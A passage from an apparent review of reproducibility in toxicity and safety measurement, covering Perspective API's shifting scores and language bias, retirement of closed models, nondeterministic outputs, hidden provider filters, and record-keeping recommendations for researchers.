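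Perspective still ranked the tweets well. A randomly chosen toxic tweet scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 90% of the time. But the number of tweets that count as toxic depends heavily on the cut-off. Ivan Lewis, one candidate in the study, received ten tweets that counted as toxic at a cut-off of 0.7 and two at 0.8.

### How it became the standard tool

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, and sorted them by purpose.

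| Purpose | Papers |
|---|---|
| Comparing Perspective with other classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
| Filtering training text for language models | 29 |
| Criticising Perspective itself | 18 |

In 140 of these papers, researchers used Perspective to measure or filter other material, so its errors passed directly into their work. The full number is probably higher, since following citations turned up 12 papers that the search had missed. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) found more than 1,400 documents on Google Scholar that mentioned the tool by January 2024, though many may not have used it.

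Perspective was free, returned a score in about a tenth of a second and required no preparation of the text. It also arrived when demand for automatic moderation was growing, and in 2017 Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal posts. Jigsaw's work with the Wikimedia organisation and the *New York Times* gave the tool credibility. Two widely used tests of language models, RealToxicityPrompts and HELM, then used it. After that, anyone who wanted results comparable with earlier ones had a reason to use Perspective, whether or not it was the best tool.

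### The same texts, different scores

Moderators benefit when a provider retrains a classifier, because slang changes and known mistakes need fixing. In one example from Jigsaw's slides, the sentence "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today." received a toxicity score of 0.82. Rieder and Skop explain that Jigsaw tried to reduce this bias by adding Wikipedia articles containing words such as "gay" to the training data as examples of harmless text. But researchers who compare results from different years need a tool that doesn't change. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group, warned that it couldn't announce them all, and gave users no way to request an earlier version.

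RealToxicityPrompts, released in 2020, contains about 100,000 sentences from the web, with equal numbers from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale. Each sentence is split into a prompt and a continuation. Testers give a language model the prompt and use Perspective to score what the model writes next. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues, 2023) rescored the original sentences in February 2023. The number of prompts above the cut-off for "toxic" fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%). Only 232 prompts moved from below the cut-off to above it. The number of full sentences in the top quarter of the scale fell from 25,000 to about 5,200.

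Some of these changes were probably improvements. Words such as "black" and "white" were common in the prompts that no longer counted as toxic, which is what we would expect if Jigsaw had reduced the bias against identity terms. Pozzobon and colleagues did not compare the old and new scores with human labels, so we can't tell from their study which version was more accurate.

HELM, a public ranking of language models, added models over several months and kept each one's original scores. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the texts its 37 models had written. The share of toxic texts changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place when its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, while a Microsoft model dropped two places with its share unchanged at 9.6%. Many models were so close together that a small change could move them several places, and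 the least toxic ones hardly moved. Still, these changes appeared when HELM had been running for only about six months.

Outdated scores also distort research on making models less toxic, because papers often copy earlier methods' published results. UDDIA, a method from 2022, scored 33.2% on a measure that averages, across prompts, the toxicity of the most toxic of 25 continuations. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts a few months after publication, the figure was 23.6%. A new method that was only as good as UDDIA would therefore have looked almost ten points better if its fresh score was compared with UDDIA's published one. UDDIA's own paper had copied its comparison figures from a 2021 paper. When all the texts were rescored together, UDDIA compared less favorably with the other methods on this measure than it had at publication.

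Rescoring only the continuations doesn't solve the problem. Researchers usually report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and the toxic group under the 2020 labels includes about 10,000 prompts that the newer version scores as non-toxic. These prompts probably lead to milder continuations. Pozzobon and colleagues found that combining old prompt scores with new continuation scores made models look less toxic than rescoring both.

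### One tool to label, filter and grade

Developers also used Perspective to filter training data for language models. Hartmann and colleagues report that Google and DeepMind removed text it flagged. Other researchers used its scores as training labels, then used Perspective again to grade the resulting models. If the same tool filters the data, labels it and grades the models, its mistakes may never show up in the results.

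Suppose 1,000 training sentences include 100 that are openly abusive, 100 that are abusive without using rude words, and 100 harmless ones in African-American English. Perspective flags the openly abusive sentences and wrongly flags the ones in African-American English, so the developer removes both groups.

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sentences | 1,000 | 800 |
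| Share flagged by Perspective | 20% | 0% |
| Share that is abusive | 20% | 12.5% |
| Share that is harmless dialect | 10% | 0% |

A model that reproduced this mix would get a perfect score from Perspective, although one in eight of its sentences would be abusive. It would also have had no chance to learn the dialect. To discover either problem, the developer would need human labels or a classifier that makes different mistakes.

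Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this circle is qualitative. They show that researchers used Perspective at each stage, but don't measure how much its errors affected any particular model.

### Higher scores for German

Perspective's errors could also create false differences between countries. Nogara and colleagues machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and scored both versions. The German version typically scored 0.085 higher, a large gap given that the median score for the English translations was 0.012. The paper understates this gap by describing the German version as 8.5% more toxic. With a cut-off of 0.7, a platform would remove ten times more tweets in German than in English.

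The higher German scores don't seem to result from machine translation softening the insults. Italian tweets scored about the same in Italian and English, and Italian tweets translated into both German and English again scored higher in German. Wikipedia summaries also scored higher in German. Earlier comparisons between languages may therefore be unreliable. One study that Nogara and colleagues cite used Perspective to conclude that German Telegram messages about the QAnon conspiracy theory were more toxic than English ones.

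A few values, identical to eight decimal places, also made up more than 10% of the German scores, which suggests a technical fault. Nogara and colleagues found that letters such as *ä* and *ö* didn't explain the repetition, because German tweets without them had the same pattern and Swedish tweets, which use some of the same letters, did not. The researchers' own classifiers also couldn't predict from a tweet's words whether it would receive one of the repeated scores.

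To go further, Nogara and colleagues would have needed access to the model or its training data. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) describe Jigsaw's multilingual model in *A New Generation of Perspective API*. They report that its labelled training data consisted of 38 million records, most of them English, and was not public. They left German out of their main results because Perspective already had a model for it. When the multilingual model went live in December 2021, it served only ten new languages. German and the other existing languages stayed on older models, which Jigsaw planned to replace later. Nogara and colleagues attribute the bias to the multilingual model, but as outsiders they could not confirm which model had scored their tweets.

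### Better than many of the alternatives

Despite these faults, researchers who wanted a free classifier often had nothing better than Perspective. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested it on random samples of tweets from a single day in September 2022. Three people per language had labelled the tweets. The study compared Perspective's identity-attack score, the closest match to hate speech, with popular open-source hate speech models and Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. The table gives average precision, which averages a classifier's precision over all levels of recall. Fewer than 2% of the tweets were hateful, so a random ranking would score below 2%.

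| Language | Perspective | Best open-source hate speech model | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 37.7% | 16.0% | 7.3% |
| Spanish | 34.1% | 11.6% | 7.2% |
| German | 18.8% | 19.3% | 5.8% |
| Portuguese | 14.5% | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| Indonesian | 11.1% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Arabic | 10.2% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| English | 10.1% | 9.0% | 4.6% |

Perspective scored highest in every language except German, where it was half a point behind. On English tweets from Nigeria, however, it scored only 8.6%, while an open-source model scored 30.9%. Even the highest scores in the table are too low for a platform to remove posts without human review. Perspective had scored 58.9% on older academic datasets in English, so anyone who relied on those would have expected far better results. The comparison with Llama is a poor guide to current language models, which are much more capable.

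The German result is compatible with the bias that Nogara and colleagues found. The two results concern different attributes, and average precision depends only on how the classifier ranks the tweets, so a classifier can score all German text too high and still do fairly well.

Jigsaw also published more about its tool than most companies do. Jigsaw's *Research* page lists public datasets, including one of about two million labelled comments, as well as open-source code and competitions to reduce bias. Hartmann and colleagues point out that this openness helps explain why Perspective's failures are so well documented. Its many known faults are therefore poor evidence that Perspective was worse than closed rivals, which outsiders had less chance to examine.

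### What the archive can preserve

Between May and August 2026, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets and benchmarks through Perspective and released the scores. They obtained scores for 5.9 million of about 6.2 million texts. Most of the failures were in languages that Perspective doesn't support, such as Turkish and Finnish. Each record contains the time of the query, an identifier that links it to the original dataset, and scores for six attributes.

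After the closure, developers of a new classifier can run it on the archived texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's. The archive could also help measure how much Perspective changed over time, because RealToxicityPrompts now has scores from 2020, 2023 and 2026. The scores from the 2023 rescoring are available in Cohere Labs' *black-box-api-challenges*.

But the archive can't provide scores for new texts, so nobody will be able to extend an old study to later posts using the same tool. It also can't recover scores from earlier versions. A researcher whose result differs from a 2019 paper's may be unable to tell whether the paper was wrong or Jigsaw had changed the model. Perspective's output doesn't include a version number, so the archive may even mix scores from before and after an update that summer.

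The archive leaves out the texts, which users have to get from the original datasets. Some of those datasets contain only the identifiers of social media posts, and deleted posts may be impossible to retrieve. Developers could train a new model to imitate the archived scores, but it would probably copy Perspective's biases and would only approximate its scores on new texts. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release Perspective's models, but Jigsaw mentioned no plan to do so in its closure notice.

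## Can results from closed language models be reproduced?

Researchers who replace Perspective with a closed language model still depend on a tool that its provider can change or withdraw. Someone who repeats such a study a year later may get different labels, or none, for four reasons:

- the model's name now leads to a newer version
- the provider has withdrawn the version that the study used
- the same version answers the same request differently from one run to the next
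- the provider has changed hidden instructions or filters around the model.

### Names that lead to a new model

A *snapshot* is a fixed version of a closed model, usually with a date in its name, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. An *alias* is a name that the provider can point to a new version. For example, Google switched the alias gemini-flash-latest to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, according to its Gemini API changelog.

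A model name with a version number can also become an alias for a different model. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, deprecated it on 8 October, and now sends requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Omar and colleagues included Gemini 3.7 Flash in the replacement tests they published in November. Anyone who repeats those tests through the Gemini API under the same model name will get answers from 3.8 Flash, and may not notice because the request still succeeds. OpenAI's moderation service has a similar problem. Hartmann and colleagues point out that it offers only one alias, omni-moderation-latest, and that the model behind it may change.

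The best-known evidence that versions differ comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?*, in which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Their first draft reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that every number in the test was prime. They tried other numbers and found that the March version tended to answer "prime" and the June version "not prime", whatever the number. GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but it had not lost an ability. Chen and colleagues later tested both prime and composite numbers and still reported a fall in accuracy, from 84% to 51%.

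The distinction between behaviour and ability matters less for labelling. A new version of a model that calls more borderline posts hateful may be as capable as the old one, but switching to it halfway through a study would make hate speech appear to rise. Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-4 answered 21% of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. A similar change in a model annotator would leave more posts without a label.

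Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, followed GPT models for longer. They gave the models the same test, predicting an electrical property of materials, at several points over 18 months. The prediction error differed from its average by up to 9% for GPT-4, 19% for GPT-3.5 and 43% for GPT-4o. They trace the GPT-4o result to a change on 20 November 2024, which is also the date in the name of a GPT-4o snapshot. The smaller figures may include ordinary variation between runs. The test has nothing to do with harmful content, but it shows how a team can detect an unexpected change.

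### Withdrawn models

A fixed snapshot protects a study from changes to a model alias only until the provider retires the snapshot. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. But it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1.

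Many of the studies described earlier used models that have gone or soon will. The table shows their status in early December 2026.

| Study | Judge or annotator | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fasching and Lelkes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Retired 28 October 2025 |
| Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant | Claude 3 Haiku | Retired 20 April 2026 |
| Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant | GPT-4 Turbo | Shutdown set for 23 October 2026 |
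| Alloula and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retired 30 November 2026 |
| *IndicSafe* | GPT-4o | Shuts down 14 January 2027 |
| *JailMeter* | GPT-4o mini | Shuts down 14 January 2027 |
| *IndicSafeEval* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Open only to past users since September 2026 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Claude Opus 4.6 | Available until at least 5 February 2027 |
| *HarmBench* | Classifier based on Llama 2 13B | Open weights, no retirement date |

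Some of these models may remain available elsewhere for a while. Amazon's and Google's cloud services set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they run, and OpenAI may sell dedicated access to a model after shutting it down. Shutdown dates can also be unclear. The August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed one GPT-4 snapshot, gpt-4-1106-preview, as both shut down in March and due to shut down in October. A user reported in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the snapshot was already unavailable.

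Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need "for ongoing and comparative studies". It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Until then, outside researchers cannot rerun studies on those models, although preserving the weights keeps a later rerun possible.

Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, measured how quickly model retirement affects published work. They collected 8,931 mentions of specific language models in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers. About 42% of the mentions involved a model that the provider had retired before the paper came out or would retire within two years of publication. Only 2.9% of the mentions involved a model retired before publication, but a third of the 172 papers that mentioned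 Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after its retirement.

The 42% figure is already out of date. When Wolfrath and colleagues compiled their shutdown dates, OpenAI had not announced one for GPT-4o, which accounts for about 1,300 of the mentions. GPT-4o is now due to shut down in January 2027, so every GPT-4o paper published since January 2025 falls within the two-year limit, which could raise the overall share to as much as 56%. Wolfrath and colleagues also used a GPT-4o snapshot to extract the model names, so soon no one will be able to repeat their own procedure in full.

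Once a model is retired, readers can't test whether it would have given the same labels again. They may still be able to check the analysis from saved data, and the model's retirement doesn't make the published result wrong.

Researchers can also lose access to open-weight models if they rent them from a hosting service. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) tested open models through a single commercial service between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, the service had withdrawn ten of the 15 models the study names, including four of the eight in its main results. In principle, anyone with suitable hardware can still run such models from their published weights. But Sarkar can't prove which weights the service was running, so a private copy might not reproduce the original set-up exactly.

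### The same request, different answers

Many studies set a model's randomness, or *temperature*, to zero and treat its labels as repeatable. The temperature *T* changes how a model turns the raw scores of possible next words into probabilities. For a choice between "unsafe", with a score of *a*, and "safe", with a score of *b*, the formula is

P(unsafe) = e^(a/T) / (e^(a/T) + e^(b/T))

If "unsafe" is half a point ahead, its probability is 62% at a temperature of 1 and more than 99% at 0.1. A temperature of zero would make the formula divide by zero, so services take the highest-scoring word instead. This removes the random draw but doesn't guarantee that the scores will be the same each time.

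The scores can vary because computers round numbers as they calculate. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model adds many numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the chip and on how many other requests the server is handling. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change the label when "safe" and "unsafe" are almost tied. If the model writes out its reasoning first, one changed word near the start can also alter everything after it. We therefore expect most unstable labels to be on borderline posts.

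This is one likely reason why GPT-4 Turbo changed some of its verdicts in a repeat run at temperature zero in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's experiment. Newer services may not let users set the temperature. Anthropic removed temperature from the October 2026 version of its API, and earlier versions reject any non-default value for Claude Opus 4.7 and later models. Google deprecated its temperature setting in July 2026. A study that specifies a temperature of zero therefore can't always be repeated under the same conditions with a newer model.

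Sarkar's results show how much repeated answers can vary on a more open-ended task. The models listed the rules and conditions in a prompt, most of which were already marked in the prompt. The overlap between two runs' lists (the items in both, divided by the items in either) averaged from 39% to 96%, depending on the model. In 72% of the combinations of model and prompt, the runs did not all return the same list. These figures don't apply to safety judging, because a yes-or-no verdict can vary much less. Reiter and colleagues, for example, got very similar hate speech labels from repeated runs.

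### Hidden instructions, filters and account suspensions

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue that a closed model is often more than a language model. The provider may add its own instructions, filter the input or output, search the web, or use what it has stored about the user. Most chat services don't publish their instructions in full. A researcher who gets different labels for the same content in March and June may be unable to tell whether the provider changed the model or something else in the system.

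Filters are a particular problem for research on harmful content because they are meant to block such texts. Suppose a judge would flag 90 of 100 harmful answers, but a filter blocks 20 of those 90 before the judge sees them. If the researchers count blocked answers as unflagged, recall is 70%. If the provider later relaxes the filter enough to let all 20 through, recall rises to 90% although the judge hasn't changed. Researchers who record blocked requests separately from the judge's verdicts can at least see when the number blocked changes.

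Closed services may also withhold the probabilities behind a verdict. Some provide them for the words the model chose, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no current closed model that provides them for every possible word. Without the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe", a team can't set its own cut-off for labelling content unsafe. Prompting the model for a confidence score doesn't solve this, because the score may not match the probability the model assigned to its answer.

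A provider can also stop a study by suspending the researchers' account, which happened often during the work for *A Coin Flip for Safety*. An interrupted run can bias the results as well as delay them. For example, if suspensions tend to follow requests about weapons, the finished part of the dataset will contain too few of those requests. Researchers could reduce this bias by shuffling the items before the run, so that the items judged before a suspension are closer to a random sample.

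### Which claims can a closed model support?

Michaelov and colleagues argue that the answer depends on the claim. The table summarises their argument, with invented examples from safety research.

| Kind of claim | Example | Is a closed model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Something is possible | A chatbot gave usable instructions for picking a lock | Yes |
| A model behaves in a certain way | It refuses 95% of harmful requests | Only if its version stays fixed and available |
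| One model differs from another | Model A refuses more often than model B | Only if researchers can also separate each model from its hidden components |
| A feature of the model explains its behaviour | Model A refuses more because of its training data | Only in principle, and only with information that providers usually withhold |
| An internal mechanism produces the behaviour | A certain part of the network triggers refusals | No |

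A single saved answer can prove that something is possible, even if the provider changes the model the next day. The other claims go beyond the collected answers, so they require a stable and identifiable model. Michaelov and colleagues accept that researchers can compare closed systems as finished products if the versions stay fixed, but think researchers can't explain why one does better. They also think closed models are the right choice for studying the effects of products that people use. A safety test of ChatGPT has to use ChatGPT, but the judge that grades its answers can be an open-weight model.

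The argument concerns research about language models, and it is a weaker objection to research that uses a model to label posts. Suppose a closed model labels 100,000 comments and people label a random sample of them. Prediction-powered inference can then use the human labels to correct the model's estimate of the rate of hate speech. The estimate still holds if the provider withdraws the model, because it depends on labels that already exist. But the researchers can no longer label next year's comments with the same model. Withdrawal is therefore a bigger problem for studies of trends, public rankings and benchmarks than for a one-off count.

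Researchers often choose closed models because they label better, as the best ones did in the hate speech test by Omar and colleagues. Michaelov and colleagues argue that reported performance alone does not justify this choice, because unstable versions and hidden components make the figures unreliable. Their argument is a good reason not to rely on a provider's benchmark scores, but it is less convincing when a team has tested both open and closed models on a sample of its own posts, since that comparison covers the labels the team will use.

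Cost and expertise are also obstacles to using large open-weight models, which need expensive hardware. Michaelov and colleagues point to services that host these models cheaply, and to publicly funded projects in the United States and Europe that let researchers examine a model's internal workings for free. They write that hosting services solve the problem of changing versions, but the withdrawals Sarkar documented show this isn't always true. A hosted open-weight model is safer than a closed one mainly because researchers can download the same model before the service drops it.

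### Open-weight results can change too

Researchers who download a model's weights can keep using the same model, but its answers also depend on how they run it. Michaelov and colleagues list hardware, software versions and *quantization* (storing the weights with fewer digits to save memory) as factors. Each can change the model's raw scores slightly, and heavy quantization can change them more. Two laboratories that run the same open-weight judge may therefore get different answers in a few borderline cases.

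With open-weight models, however, researchers can record these conditions and try to recreate them. They need to save the exact weights as well as the model's name, because the developer can update or remove the public copy. If the licence allows it, they can also deposit a copy with the study. This makes an exact rerun possible in principle, although old software may eventually stop working on new machines.

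### What should researchers keep?

No single precaution deals with all four problems.

| Precaution | What it secures | What it doesn't secure |
|---|---|---|
| Use a dated snapshot | The name won't normally lead to a new version during the study | Access after retirement, or identical answers |
| Save the prompts and every raw output | Others can check the analysis and look for mistakes | New answers from the same model |
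| Rescore a fixed test set at intervals | The team can detect a change | The cause of the change |
| Repeat the study with a stored open-weight model | Others can rerun at least one version of the study | The closed model's own labels |
| Keep the human labels with the data | Others can test any later model on the same items | Agreement on what counts as harmful |

Sarkar's study shows the value of keeping raw outputs. The 293 saved answers were enough to recalculate most of the results after half the models in the main table were no longer available. They also exposed weaknesses in the original analysis, and only one of the seven claims and assumptions that Sarkar re-examined remained strongly supported. But the saved outputs couldn't establish why the original study had described DeepSeek's models as inaccessible. Sarkar now suspects that the study's own program timed out after 60 seconds,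 but this can't be confirmed because the provider has withdrawn the DeepSeek model in question.

The team needs to store these files itself. OpenAI planned to shut down both its service for saving reusable prompts and its platform for running evaluations on 30 November 2026. A complete record includes the full text of each prompt, the settings, the date, any model name the provider returned, and all labels, refusals and errors. The team may need to restrict access to the raw answers from safety tests because some contain dangerous instructions.

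A fixed test set works best if the team compares individual labels as well as totals. Suppose a model labels the same 400 posts in January and April. It newly flags 30 posts in April and no longer flags 12, so the flagged share rises by 4.5 percentage points. If *b* and *c* are the numbers of changes in each direction and *n* is the number of posts, the margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

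This gives 3.1 points, so the rise is probably not chance. If the same number of labels had changed, but 21 in each direction, the flagged share would have stayed the same. The team should also run the test twice on the same day to learn how many labels change without any update. If it finds a real change partway through a project, it can relabel everything with one version or have people check a separate sample from each period.

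A second run with an open-weight model tests whether the conclusion depends on the choice of model. If both models' labels show that abuse rose after a change in moderation policy, readers can reproduce that finding with the open-weight model. Agreement between the models is only limited evidence that the conclusion is right, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Human labels, kept separately for each annotator, provide a check that doesn't depend on any model provider.

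### Ten requirements for a shared tool

Individual teams can document a closed tool but can't keep it running. Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers should build and govern their own tools for measuring toxicity, and they set out ten requirements for these tools.

| Requirement | What the tool or its managers should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Record the model, data and metric behind each result, and give every version a fixed name that papers can cite |
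| Validity | State what the tool measures and where it stops being suitable |
| Context | Take account of the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation |
| Uncertainty | Base scores on how far people agree, not on the model's confidence |
| Languages | Test each language and report its results separately |
| Independence | Keep the tool open-source, free of any one vendor and separate from what it evaluates |
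| Transparency | Open the weights, training data and labelling rules to outside auditors |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with the affected communities and preserve their disagreements |
| Accountability | Publish regular independent audits and the changes that follow |
| Sustainability | Spread the funding so that no single funder can end the project by leaving |

According to Hartmann and colleagues, no available classifier meets the first two requirements together. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, was trained on Jigsaw's public datasets and so inherited Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. Guard models such as Llama Guard let users write their own definition of harm, but few users record which version of a prompt they used, and without that record, results from a fixed model are no more reproducible than those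 from a closed model accessed through an alias.

Some of the requirements conflict. A tool that considers who is speaking and to whom needs personal information about them, while transparency requires publishing more about the data and the people who labelled it. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge this risk to privacy. They haven't built a tool or estimated its cost, but they point to examples of shared management. Meta started Dynabench, a platform for testing language models, and in 2022 transferred it to the non-profit MLCommons instead of closing it. The open-source lm-evaluation-harness gives each of its tests a version number and records every change that would affect the results.

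Their most urgent advice is to save Perspective scores, with the query date and cut-off, before the service closes. For new projects, they recommend open-weight models with clear versions and human labels where possible.

### What do journals and conferences require?

There are still few rules on closed models. Michaelov and colleagues found only one policy that addresses them directly. It comes from ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to major conferences on language technology and tells its reviewers not to demand comparisons with closed models. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has a more general rule in its 2025 checklist for authors. The conference accepts that access to a closed model may be limited but expects other researchers to have some way to reproduce or verify the results.

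Medical journals have reporting checklists that include the exact model version, but Wolfrath and colleagues note that authors follow them inconsistently. They want journals to require the full version name, just as clinical studies report a drug's lot number, and to record the query date in a separate field. Michaelov and colleagues would go further and let reviewers reject a paper that uses a closed model without justifying its conclusions.

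Requiring authors to share their materials may not be enough to make results reproducible. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues, 2025) examined 640 papers and found persistent gaps in the code, version details and instructions that authors provided. Some conferences award badges to papers whose materials pass a review, but Siddiq and colleagues found that a badge often showed that the materials existed and didn't reliably show that someone else could run them.
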